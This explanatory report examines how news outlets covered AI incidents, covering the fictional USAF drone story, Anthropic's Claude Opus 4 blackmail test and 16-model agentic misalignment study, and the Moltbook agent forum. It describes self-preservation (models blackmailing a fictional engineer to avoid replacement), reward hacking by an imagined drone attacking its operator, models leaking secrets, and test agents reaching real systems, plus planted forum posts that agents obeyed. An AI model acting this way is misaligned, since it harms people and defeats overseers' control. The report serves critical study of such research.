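# How the news media cover AI safety, AI agent incidents and the military AI dispute, and how reliable that coverage is

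## How an AI incident becomes a news story

AI safety is research and policy aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. News organisations cover it when a developer publishes a worrying test result, when an AI product fails in use, or when governments and companies fight over the technology. Two subjects recur in the coverage from 2023 to late 2026. One is the conduct of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The other is a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department over how the military may use those models.

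Most readers cannot check these stories, since the evidence usually sits on a company's servers. The stories are also used as data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents to inform policy. The monitor uses news articles as its source material, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so a newspaper's mistake can end up in the statistics that officials read.

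### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run code, browse the web, send messages or change files to complete a task. Gruppetta, in *What makes an AI agent different from a chatbot?*, uses the example of sorting a folder of photographs. A chatbot explains how to sort them and leaves the work to the owner, while an agent moves the files itself, checks the result and picks its next step. The owner may notice a chatbot's bad advice before acting on it, but if an agent wrongly classes half the pictures as duplicates, it may delete them before the owner looks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, likewise says that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly.

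The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the term "scaffolding", which engineers use for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Many products can use the same model with different scaffolding, so a story that names only the model leaves out much of the system.

Researchers do not agree on exactly where chatbots end and agents begin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Staufer and colleagues included in their survey only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, choose their tools and change things on a computer. The Associated Press added "AI agent" to its stylebook in May 2026 and advises writers to explain the technology's specific use, according to *AP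 Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026).

The advice is sound because the word covers very different amounts of supervision. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale of autonomy, from a user who directs the work to one who only watches. ChatGPT Agent alone spans several of those levels, so a reader can't tell from "ChatGPT deleted the files" how much a person was steering.

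Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to isolate them from other systems. They score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. They report some of the results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests and known risks. So a reporter who finds alarming behaviour in a system card is often reading about a situation that testers built on purpose, with no customers involved. Public safety information about agents is also limited. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed had their own system cards, and only nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. Their index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries.

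### From the event to the headline

A screenshot of one question and one answer may show a chatbot's whole mistake, but a screenshot seldom shows all of an agent's. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) describes an agent incident as a trajectory of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on other systems. The cause may lie many steps before the damage. To find it, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system (or access to it) and information about the tools, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

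The developer or the deployer (the organisation that put the agent to work) holds nearly all of that evidence. Even the user may have little. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of their 30 agents show users a detailed trace of actions, while twelve offer no usage monitoring or only a notice about rate limits. Logs may also be deleted over time. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually might escape notice for longer than six months.

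News of the event then gets out through a company disclosure, a leak or a social media post. The company has the logs, but it also has an interest in protecting its image. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did "while remaining self-protective about responsibility". A leak may avoid that problem, but the leaker chooses which documents to pass on, and the reporter may never see the rest. A post from the person affected is quick and firsthand, but its author saw only what was on their screen and may have guessed at the cause or made up the whole story.

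Some accounts of AI incidents never reach the public. California requires large AI developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these reports are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025) and the text of the statute as published by Counsel Stack.

The wording of a disclosure probably has a large effect on the news coverage that follows. The best evidence comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. When a study had found only a correlation, 81 per cent of news stories made a stronger causal claim than the paper if the press release had done so, compared with 18 per cent if it had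 not. The study cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, and its findings about universities may not apply to AI companies. Sumner and colleagues could check each press release against a published paper, but outsiders often have nothing comparable for checking a company's post about an agent incident, and the company may have an incentive to play the event down.

The first reporter turns this material into a story, usually on a deadline. Reporting can add valuable evidence, such as a second witness, a document, or an engineer who explains why the company's version does not make sense. It can also add comment from experts who, like the reporter, have not seen the logs. Asking the company may not help much, especially if the reporter has only an afternoon to wait for a reply. When Staufer and colleagues sent developers their draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections,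 23 per cent replied at all, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Other outlets then republish the story. A wire agency such as the Associated Press or Reuters sells its copy to outlets that may shorten it and write their own headlines. Other newsrooms rewrite the first report without doing new reporting. When details are lost, they are usually the qualifications. Sumner and colleagues note that nearly all press releases and news stories put their main claims first. An editor who cuts from the bottom is therefore likely to cut the paragraph explaining that the incident took place in a test. A rewriter may also drop the link to the original document, so a reader who finds the same claim in ten places can easily mistake one source for ten. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to avoid "derivative rewrites that add no reporting and obscure the original source". Headlines lose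 the most detail because they have the least room, and at many outlets someone other than the reporter writes them.

If the story turns out to be wrong, the outlet can correct part of it or retract it entirely. Rewrites published by other outlets stay as they are unless those outlets notice the change and act on it.

Incident databases come last, and they differ greatly in how they handle later reporting. Human editors curate the AI Incident Database, which held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. They record allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether each is true. When later reporting undermines the core of an entry, Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to revise it or, if necessary, remove it from the incident collection. Thought experiments and failures that occur only in testing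 are generally excluded.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. Language models sort clusters of articles into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. When an entry is created, a model writes its title and summary from three articles, chosen partly by the ranking of the outlets that ran them, which presumably favours big general outlets over the trade press. The OECD says it does not verify the articles. The system keeps adding articles to the entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be misfiled as separate events. A correction published in the second week would therefore leave the original summary unchanged and might be recorded as a new incident.

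### Seven types of error

Coverage of AI incidents can go wrong at any of these stages. The errors fall into seven types, and one story can contain several.

1. A hypothetical or test reported as an event: the story presents a thought experiment, forecast or laboratory test as something that happened in the world.
2. A human's act credited to an AI: a person wrote the message, gave the order or staged the scene, and the story names a machine as the author.
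3. Harm blamed on the wrong system: the harm is real, but the story ties it to a model, product or company that did not cause it, or that nobody has shown to have caused it.
4. Human decisions left out: an AI did act, but the story omits the people who set it up, gave it access, switched off a safeguard or approved the result.
5. Technical details garbled: the story gets the mechanism wrong, for instance by confusing a model with a product built on it.
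6. Quotations or claims not verified: the reporter prints words or assertions without confirming that the person said them or that the evidence supports them.
7. Events missed or reported late: an incident gets no coverage, or gets it long after reporters could have found it.

Some mistakes about who did what have technical causes. Six of the 30 agents in the index of Staufer and colleagues identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, and 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. A website's owner may therefore not know whether a person or a program left a comment. A product's name also does not establish whose model it was using. Almost all the agents in the index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine let the customer choose among model suppliers. Atherton and McGregor forbid their editors to infer who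 developed a system from its visual style or market share.

Omitted human decisions are harder to catch, because every sentence in the story can be true. A story about an agent that wiped a company's records may not mention that somebody gave it access. Atherton and McGregor count an AI system as implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it, but they add that this does not make the system the only or even the main cause. News stories often leave out that qualification. Reporters now also use AI tools themselves, which adds a newer risk to verification. Under the guide's rules, database editors must open the source before relying on any quotation, date or citation supplied by an AI, and that rule would work equally well in newsrooms.

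Events the press missed need a different method, because there is no story to compare with the record. A researcher has to start with a filing, a log or a late disclosure and check what the press published at the time. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be over-represented, and harm inside private organisations to be under-represented.

### Sensationalism and factual error

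Critics of AI coverage often confuse sensationalism, which is emphasis or tone that goes beyond the evidence, with factual error, which is a statement that the evidence contradicts. A story can have either without the other. Suppose an agent deletes one unimportant file during a trial. An accurate account of the trial under the headline "AI agent runs amok" is sensational, though an editor would struggle to find a false statement to correct. A dry report of the same trial could still contain a factual error, such as naming the wrong company as the agent's maker.

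A writer can add emphasis just by placing events side by side. In the *Fortune* opinion column *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) grouped three unrelated events and wrote that three in three weeks "is a pattern". Even if each event happened as described, whether three events with different operators form a pattern is a matter of argument, and the magazine labelled the piece as commentary. Coverage can also understate an incident, as when a reporter repeats a company's mild phrase for a serious failure. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reads the research as showing that AI coverage in general tends to rely on industry sources.

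The line between tone and fact blurs mostly around verbs. Sumner and colleagues graded causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "might increase" and "increases" are two steps apart. Dropping "might" makes a sentence livelier but also changes what it asserts. Anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human thoughts, wishes or intentions, can also blur the line. Staufer and colleagues write that agents "pursue" goals and "choose" tools, and explain in a footnote that they mean computational processes and imply no human-like intention. News stories rarely have footnotes to make this clear. Somebody can check the claim "The agent opened a connection to an outside server" against a log. "The agent tried to escape" may be a loose description of the same log entry, or it may be a further claim about what the system was aiming at, which would need separate evidence.

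## A thought experiment and a laboratory test reported as real events, 2023 and 2025

In June 2023 news outlets in several countries reported a thought experiment, in which an AI-controlled US Air Force drone "killed" its operator, as a simulation that had actually been run. In May 2025 reporters wrote that Claude Opus 4, a new Anthropic model, had tried to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. The model had done this in a test with a published method and a measured rate, but the engineer was a fictional character. The second story is much more reliable than the first, though some of the headlines looked alike.

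### The drone that "killed" its operator

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held a conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, and two of its editors wrote up the event. Robinson and Bridgewater, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covered everything from Ukrainian drones to late payments in the defence industry. They gave a few paragraphs to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" (Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.)

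Hamilton described a drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Each refusal kept the drone from earning points, so in Hamilton's account it killed the operator. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

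Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. The problem is familiar in machine learning, which made the story easy to believe. Hamilton also told it as something that had happened. Robinson and Bridgewater quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation", and they introduced the episode as "one simulated test".

The news site Vice picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. The Reuters fact check *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) gives Vice's first headline as "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". Insider's headline said a drone had "tried to attack its human operator", and Fox News ran "US military AI drone simulation kills operator before being told it is bad". Channel 4's fact check, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator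 in USAF Simulated Test*, quotes both. The Guardian (2023) opened with "a virtual test staged by the US military" and attributed the account to an official.

These outlets had a better source than most AI stories have. Hamilton was a named officer speaking on the record about work within the colonel's own area of responsibility, and a respectable society had published the quotation. But Hamilton was the only source, and the reporters had the quotation second hand. Vice asked Hamilton's unit and the society for comment, and the Guardian asked the society and the Air Force. Neither outlet got an immediate answer, and both published without one.

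Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Insider that the service had not conducted any such simulation and that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". On Friday 2 June the society added a notice to its report, in which Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken. He said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," Hamilton told the society, because the outcome was plausible without it.

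The two explanations don't fit together well, because it is hard to think of a context in which "we were training it in simulation" means that no training took place. Before the specialist defence site The War Zone had Hamilton's retraction, its *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* also suggested that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at a base in Florida. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) conceded that outsiders could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and its fact-checkers could not find out where the thought experiment came from. Still, the story rested entirely on Hamilton's word, and he withdrew it. As Channel 4 concluded, that leaves no evidence that the simulation took place and strong evidence that it did not.

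Reporters could have found reasons for doubt on the first day. While it still thought the test was real, The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval for a lethal strike could attack the human who was withholding approval. It also asked why engineers would deduct points for attacking their own side when they could block such attacks entirely, for instance with geofencing (software limits on where a drone can operate). For the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, a reporter spent several hours of one morning talking to experts in defence and AI, and found all of them "very sceptical". One of them, the aerospace engineer Steve Wright, explained that designers include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first if it does something strange. The BBC published after Hamilton's retraction, so it had an easier job than Vice, but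 reporters could have made the same calls before the retraction.

### Who corrected the drone story, and how

Vice changed its article three times in eleven hours. At 8:37 on Thursday evening it put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual person had died. Shortly before 1 a.m. it added the Air Force's denial to the story and headline, and at 7:30 a.m. it added Hamilton's retraction to both. It listed all three changes, with their times, at the foot of the page.

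Business Insider went further and rewrote its piece around the retraction. *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning* (2023) states above the text that the episode "never actually happened", so someone who reads only the top of the page gets the right idea. It also has a labelled correction at the end.

Other outlets added the new facts without rewriting the original story. The War Zone changed its headline and inserted Hamilton's retraction near the top, but its first sentence still presents the simulated test as the colonel's current account. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* has the denial and an update note near the end, after several paragraphs that recount the test as fact. Its headline also attributes to the Air Force a claim that the Air Force had denied.

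The Irish Times (2023) ran the Guardian's copy on 2 June with the Air Force's denial but without Hamilton's retraction. It improved slightly on the earlier Guardian text by writing that the official "has claimed" the test took place, where the Guardian had written "said". The worst headline came from the technology site TweakTown. *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* was still online in May 2026, almost three years later. The article explains that the death was simulated, then quotes the Air Force denying that there was any simulation.

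The correction spread less widely than the story. SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023), a fact check from south-eastern Europe, found on 20 June that a significant share of the region's media had not reported Hamilton's clarification. Reuters found Instagram posts that shared the story after the retraction, some with Vice's original headline.

A column in Fast Company Middle East's *POV* blamed the mistake on tired reporters and pressure to publish quickly, and asked other journalists to slow down. The newsletter dot.LA blamed the hunt for clicks and complained that sources were not properly scrutinised. It then credited Hamilton with writing the society's blog post, which Robinson and Bridgewater had written. DefenseScoop (2023), a trade publication, returned to the subject on 14 June to ask what the Pentagon could learn, and by then it correctly called the scenario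 a thought experiment.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. Its subsection "Opportunistic blackmail" describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also told the model, in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work), to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

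The programmer Simon Willison quoted the results in a blog post. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs of the scenario even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

The test's design left the model few other ways to respond. In versions that allowed a wider range of actions, Anthropic found a strong preference for ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84 per cent figure therefore applies to a scenario in which the testers had supplied a motive and a secret and removed most of the alternatives.

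News stories differed in how early they mentioned this. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) appeared in the magazine *Fortune* on 23 May. A summary above the article places the blackmail "in a fictional test". The first paragraph omits that qualification. According to Fortune (2025), the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". Anthropic had also written "often", but it began its sentence with "In these scenarios". Without that phrase, a result about one experiment becomes a general statement about the model. Nolan explained the fictional set-up in the second paragraph, so only readers who skipped the summary and stopped before that paragraph would have missed it.

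Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) discussed the test only after the model's safety rating. Axios was careful to say that the rating had largely to do with nuclear and biological weapons, but it was less careful about the test, describing the emails as fictional ones about the model's "creators". The engineer in the emails worked for the made-up company and had not created the model. Ynetnews made the same mistake in its headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, although the article mentions the fictional company further down.

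International Business Times' *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* shows that calling an event a test doesn't make clear that the people threatened were fictional. The headline includes the word "test", and the opening refers to "safety testing". But the opening also describes the model threatening "engineers who tried to deactivate it", and the next paragraph mentions "team members discussing its removal". A reader could reasonably think that Anthropic's own staff tried to shut the model down and received threats. Quartz avoided this problem by referring to a "fictional supervisor".

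PC Gamer put the 84 per cent figure in its headline, then wrote in the article that the number "requires context" and supplied it. *Fortune*, Axios, Ynetnews, International Business Times and PC Gamer all left out of their headlines that the scenario was fictional. *Fortune* told readers this at the start of its article, but International Business Times did not.

These faults are smaller than those in the drone coverage, because the test took place and anyone could compare the stories with the system card. Most were faults of emphasis, but describing the fictional characters as the model's creators was a factual error that an editor could easily have fixed.

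### The follow-up across 16 models

Anthropic then checked whether only its own model behaved this way. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, placed 16 leading models from several developers in hypothetical companies. The models were assigned harmless business goals and could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. The researchers then introduced a threat. In some versions, the company planned to replace the model with an updated one. In others, the company changed direction, so its goals no longer matched the one it had assigned to the model.

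Models from every developer in the study acted against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. Some blackmailed people or leaked secrets. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to a person's death.

VentureBeat's article opened by saying that the models had shown "a willingness to actively sabotage their employers", and explained in the next paragraph that the companies were simulated. It later said that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions". Fortune's coverage (2025) was calmer, reporting that the models would normally refuse harmful requests and that Anthropic had pushed them toward harmful actions by limiting their choices.

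Anthropic itself, like VentureBeat, described the models as making choices, writing that they "consistently chose harm over failure". Sumner and colleagues found that health news tends to exaggerate when the press release does, and something similar may have happened here. But Anthropic also wrote that current systems are generally not eager to cause harm and prefer ethical means when they have them. A reporter could write a frightening or a reassuring story about the same experiments by quoting only one of these statements.

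### What a contrived test can show

The case for covering such tests is that they show what a model might do. If a developer believes its safety training rules out blackmail, a single run that ends in blackmail proves the belief wrong, however odd the circumstances. Car crash tests are useful for a similar reason, even though they don't measure how often drivers crash. The Anthropic study supports the conclusion that current safety training does not reliably prevent blackmail. Reporting it also gives customers a chance to decide, before anything goes wrong, how much access an agent should have.

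Critics can rightly object that a contrived scenario is little help in estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use. That frequency is the rate at which agents land in such a situation, multiplied by the rate at which they then respond with blackmail. The laboratory test can estimate only the second rate. If one email task in a million combined a threatened replacement, a usable secret and no better option, a response rate of 84 per cent would produce less than one case of blackmail per million tasks. The first rate could grow a great deal if companies start giving agents whole mailboxes and goals to protect.

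Even the second number may not apply in real offices. The testers put an affair and a dismissal in the same scenario, as a novelist might, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may have been continuing the plot. If so, that is a reason to distrust the exact percentage, but a threat would do a real engineer the same harm whether the model was pursuing a goal or finishing a story.

The objection is therefore strong against a headline that gives a rate without the test conditions, but weak against covering the test at all. Quartz quoted a sentence from the system card that is about right: the versions Anthropic tested "can be made to act inappropriately" in the service of self-preservation. The phrase "often resorts to" describes a habit rather than what is possible under pressure, and the evidence for it came from a scenario that Anthropic had built to produce the behaviour.

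The drone story fails even the more modest standard because nobody had built the system, so there was no behaviour that could have surprised anyone. The blackmail test's result is evidence because the test could have come out differently. A thought experiment can still explain why reward hacking would be dangerous in a weapon, and Hamilton may have been right that the outcome is plausible.

In mid-2025 Anthropic said it knew of no case of this kind of misalignment in real use, whether with its own models or anyone else's. This is somewhat reassuring, although a company can only know of cases that somebody has noticed. Tests can also affect systems outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached real systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

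## Moltbook, the social network said to be run by AI agents, early 2026

Moltbook was an online forum, laid out like Reddit, where only AI agents were supposed to post. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, launched it in late January 2026. Within a week news outlets were reporting that the agents had founded a religion and were plotting against humanity. Reports that people had faked the posts soon followed. Both kinds of report were weak because hardly anyone could tell which posts came from agents and which came from people.

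### How an agent came to post

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant created by Peter Steinberger and formerly called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps. The University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* explains that posting to a forum is just another command for such a program, much like editing a Word document.

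The owner first told the agent to look at Moltbook, and the agent could then register an account. The owner claimed the account by posting a code from Moltbook on their own social media page, according to Field (2026), *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, The Verge. After that, the agent could post through an API, a channel meant for programs.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes two text files that shaped what an agent wrote. SOUL.md set its personality (tone, interests and limits). SKILL.md, which came from Moltbook, suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". A timer started the agent every four hours or more. The agent then read the forum, posted or commented if its model produced something to say, and stopped until the next round. So an agent might write about being an AI because the site had suggested the subject, even if its owner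 never touched it again.

Owners could also step in whenever they liked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that one owner might say "Post about whatever you want", another might set a topic, and a third might supply text for the agent to post word for word. All three posts would look the same to a reader. Alexander later searched X for owners' prompts and found only four descriptions of them, most of which amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral".

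Moltbook's verification code proved only that somebody controlled a social media page. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker, got a verified Moltbook account in the name of Grok, xAI's chatbot, by tricking Grok into posting a code on X.

### Ten days of coverage

On 30 January The Washington Times (2026) reported that "only the autonomous units themselves can post and reply". Moltbook described itself this way, but the claim was wrong because an agent's owner could dictate a post.

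Screenshots spread on X that weekend. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared one in which an agent called for spaces where humans could not watch. He called the activity on Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently" ("takeoff" means a sudden, runaway improvement in AI). Another X user said that agents had formed a "Church of Molt" with "No human input", and The Express Tribune reproduced the post in *Moltbook Mirror*.

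The New York Post said in a headline, preserved in Awesome Capital's *Moltbook is new social media platform exclusively for AI* (2026), that "some bots plot humanity's downfall". Small's *‘We Are the New Gods’* (2026), in the magazine *Entrepreneur*, described the bots as "Plotting Against Humans". Both stories quoted the same manifesto, from an account named "evil". But a manifesto on a public forum is not a plot, which requires a plan and some step towards carrying it out. Such posts were also rare. Even with search phrases as loose as "humans are", Li found anti-human content in only 0.43 per cent of posts from before the site's first shutdown.

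Other reporters were more careful. The New York Times interviewed the programmer Simon Willison, who was amused that the bots had prompted each other to talk like machines from a classic science fiction novel. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* put the main uncertainty in a subheading: "We have no idea how much of it fake".

*Fortune*'s coverage of Moltbook was inconsistent within a single week. On 31 January, *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026) repeated the suggestion that the site might be the most interesting place on the internet. On 3 February, the magazine wrote that the conversations about exterminating humanity appeared "to be largely fake" (Fortune, 2026). Three days later it ran an Associated Press story under a headline in which agents "plot to overthrow humans". The story itself, *Moltbook, the Reddit for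 bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), was cautious. It quoted experts who thought the panic was premature, and it mentioned in the first paragraph that some people seemed to be posing as AI.

By then Karpathy had moderated his view. He wrote that much of the content was "explicitly prompted and fake", but he still thought a network of so many capable agents was unprecedented.

### The exposed database

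The first hard evidence came from people who examined the site's technical setup. O'Reilly found that Moltbook's database was open to the public and contained every registered agent's secret key, which anyone could use to post as that agent. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* first reported the exposure. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media's reporters confirmed it themselves and demonstrated it with O'Reilly's permission.

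The cloud security firm Wiz found the same flaw independently. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how its researchers came across a database key in the site's public code within minutes. The key let them read 1.5 million agent credentials, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. It also let them rewrite other people's posts, which they confirmed by editing a live one. Wiz alerted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and the last vulnerability was fixed at 1 a.m. (UTC) on 1 February.

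In the days when the famous screenshots appeared, a security flaw let a stranger post as any agent or alter its posts. That is a good reason to distrust any single screenshot, but it doesn't show that an impostor wrote one. The flaw also matters less than it seems to for the question of whether humans wrote the posts, because owners could already post as their own agents with a simple API request, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an AI had sent it.

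### Eighty-eight agents per person?

The most widely repeated figure was 88 agents per human owner. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, and Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the database. Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". Fortune (2026) wrote that the finding alone could "puncture the mythos" around the site.

The figure of 88 is an average over registrations, and registration was free. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told the Associated Press that he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million total includes those accounts, he is responsible for two thirds of it.

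Most accounts also wrote nothing. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* reported roughly 42,000 posts and 233,000 comments when the site claimed 1.5 million agents. Even if each post and comment had come from a different account, more than four fifths of the accounts would have written nothing. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 27,269 agents over nine days. In the first version of the Tsinghua University study, dated 7 February, Li counted 22,020 agents that had written something and identified 18,651 owner accounts.

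| Agents counted | Owners | Agents per owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million registered | 17,000 | 88 |
| 500,000 registered, without Nagli's million | 17,000 | 29 |
| 22,020 that had written something | 18,651 | 1.2 |

The figure in the last row may be slightly low, because nearly a third of the owner accounts had no followers and one person could have set up several accounts. Still, there seem to have been few "fleets" outside the registration figures.

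No version of the ratio shows who wrote the posts, because a person can dictate an agent's posts or let it post on a timer, whether they have one agent or 88. If anything, a high ratio is evidence against hand-written posts, since nobody can type for 88 accounts at once. Wiz did prove that 1.5 million was never a count of participants, so Small's article was wrong to say that 1.5 million agents were communicating with each other.

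### Who wrote the viral posts?

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked for the origins of the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

9to5Mac reported that Stewart had found the posts "were fake", but that is true only of the third. For the other two, Stewart had found a motive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander noticed something similar about Eudaemon_0, a prominent agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. Its owner had made its favourite messaging app. The owner may have dictated the campaign, but an agent that spends its days on a messaging app is also likely to post about messaging unprompted. In either case, the posts look more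 like advertising than conspiracy, though we still don't know who chose the words.

*MIT Technology Review* went further in an article that called Moltbook "AI theater". An early version said that the post Karpathy shared "was written by a human pretending to be a bot". Business Today (2026) presented this as the magazine's finding, and NDTV repeated the claim. A person may well have written the post, but Stewart's checks on posts about the same subject had established only a commercial connection.

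The magazine also argued more broadly that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up the accounts and supplied the prompts. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this argument with approval in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026). Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai, whom the magazine interviewed, said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The word "explicit" goes too far. His claim is true if installing an agent and giving it a personality counts as directing everything it later writes, but by that standard no AI agent is autonomous, and the word "autonomous" can't distinguish an agent whose owner dictates a manifesto from one that posts while its owner is asleep.

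### Telling agents from people

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, analysed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. Li quotes its conclusion that attributing posts to humans or AI was "fundamentally ambiguous". O'Reilly told The Verge that human authorship was "close to impossible to measure" because everything arrives through the API.

Software that detects AI writing helps only a little in judging whether an agent came up with a post. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, from a company that sells such a detector, found that most of its sample was AI-generated and that the few human-written posts drew a disproportionate share of the conversation. But a person can ask ChatGPT for a frightening manifesto and paste it in, and the detector would correctly label the text as AI-written even though the idea didn't come from an agent.

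Li used the timing of posts instead. An agent running on its timer should post at regular intervals, while prompts from its owner will make the intervals irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. In the version dated 12 February, Li classed 15.3 per cent of the scored accounts as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear.

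These figures are shaky. Five days earlier, using a shorter period and a lower minimum number of posts, Li had put the shares at 26.5, 36.8 and 36.7 per cent. Euronews (2026) published those earlier figures on 12 February, when they were out of date. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the labels on, and 82 per cent of accounts had posted too rarely to get a score. In the first version, irregular accounts also had more promotional content and more throwaway owners, which supported the method, but neither link appeared in the second version.

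Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the breach and reset every agent's credentials. Li uses the restart as the main test of the method, but writes in one place that human-operated accounts returned first and in another that timer-driven ones did. The outage could also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, five times before the shutdown and once after it, with a 48-hour gap between, would score about 1.4 and be classed as human-influenced even if no human had intervened. Li describes calculating the gaps from all of an account's posts in time order. If that included the outage, the 54.8 per cent figure for human-influenced accounts is too high. In the periods after the restart, Li's autonomous share was between 39 and 48 per cent.

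Journalists' favourite line was Li's statement that "no viral phenomenon originated from a clearly autonomous agent". Li looked for the first account to use certain keywords on each of six themes, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos. Two of the six accounts had no usable score, three posted irregularly and one was in between. But if only 15 per cent of scored accounts count as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time. An owner can also prompt an agent at odd hours without telling it what to say.

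### Was it all fake?

AI agents did post on Moltbook, so the claim in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 on 12 February that "everything about Moltbook is hype" is false if taken literally. Alexander had asked his own agent to take part, and its comments resembled all the others. He also noted that comments were arriving too fast for people to be typing them all. The security firm Zenity Labs planted posts containing a harmless request to contact its website, and agents in many places read the posts and did so. Zenity found no sign of large-scale collaboration among the agents.

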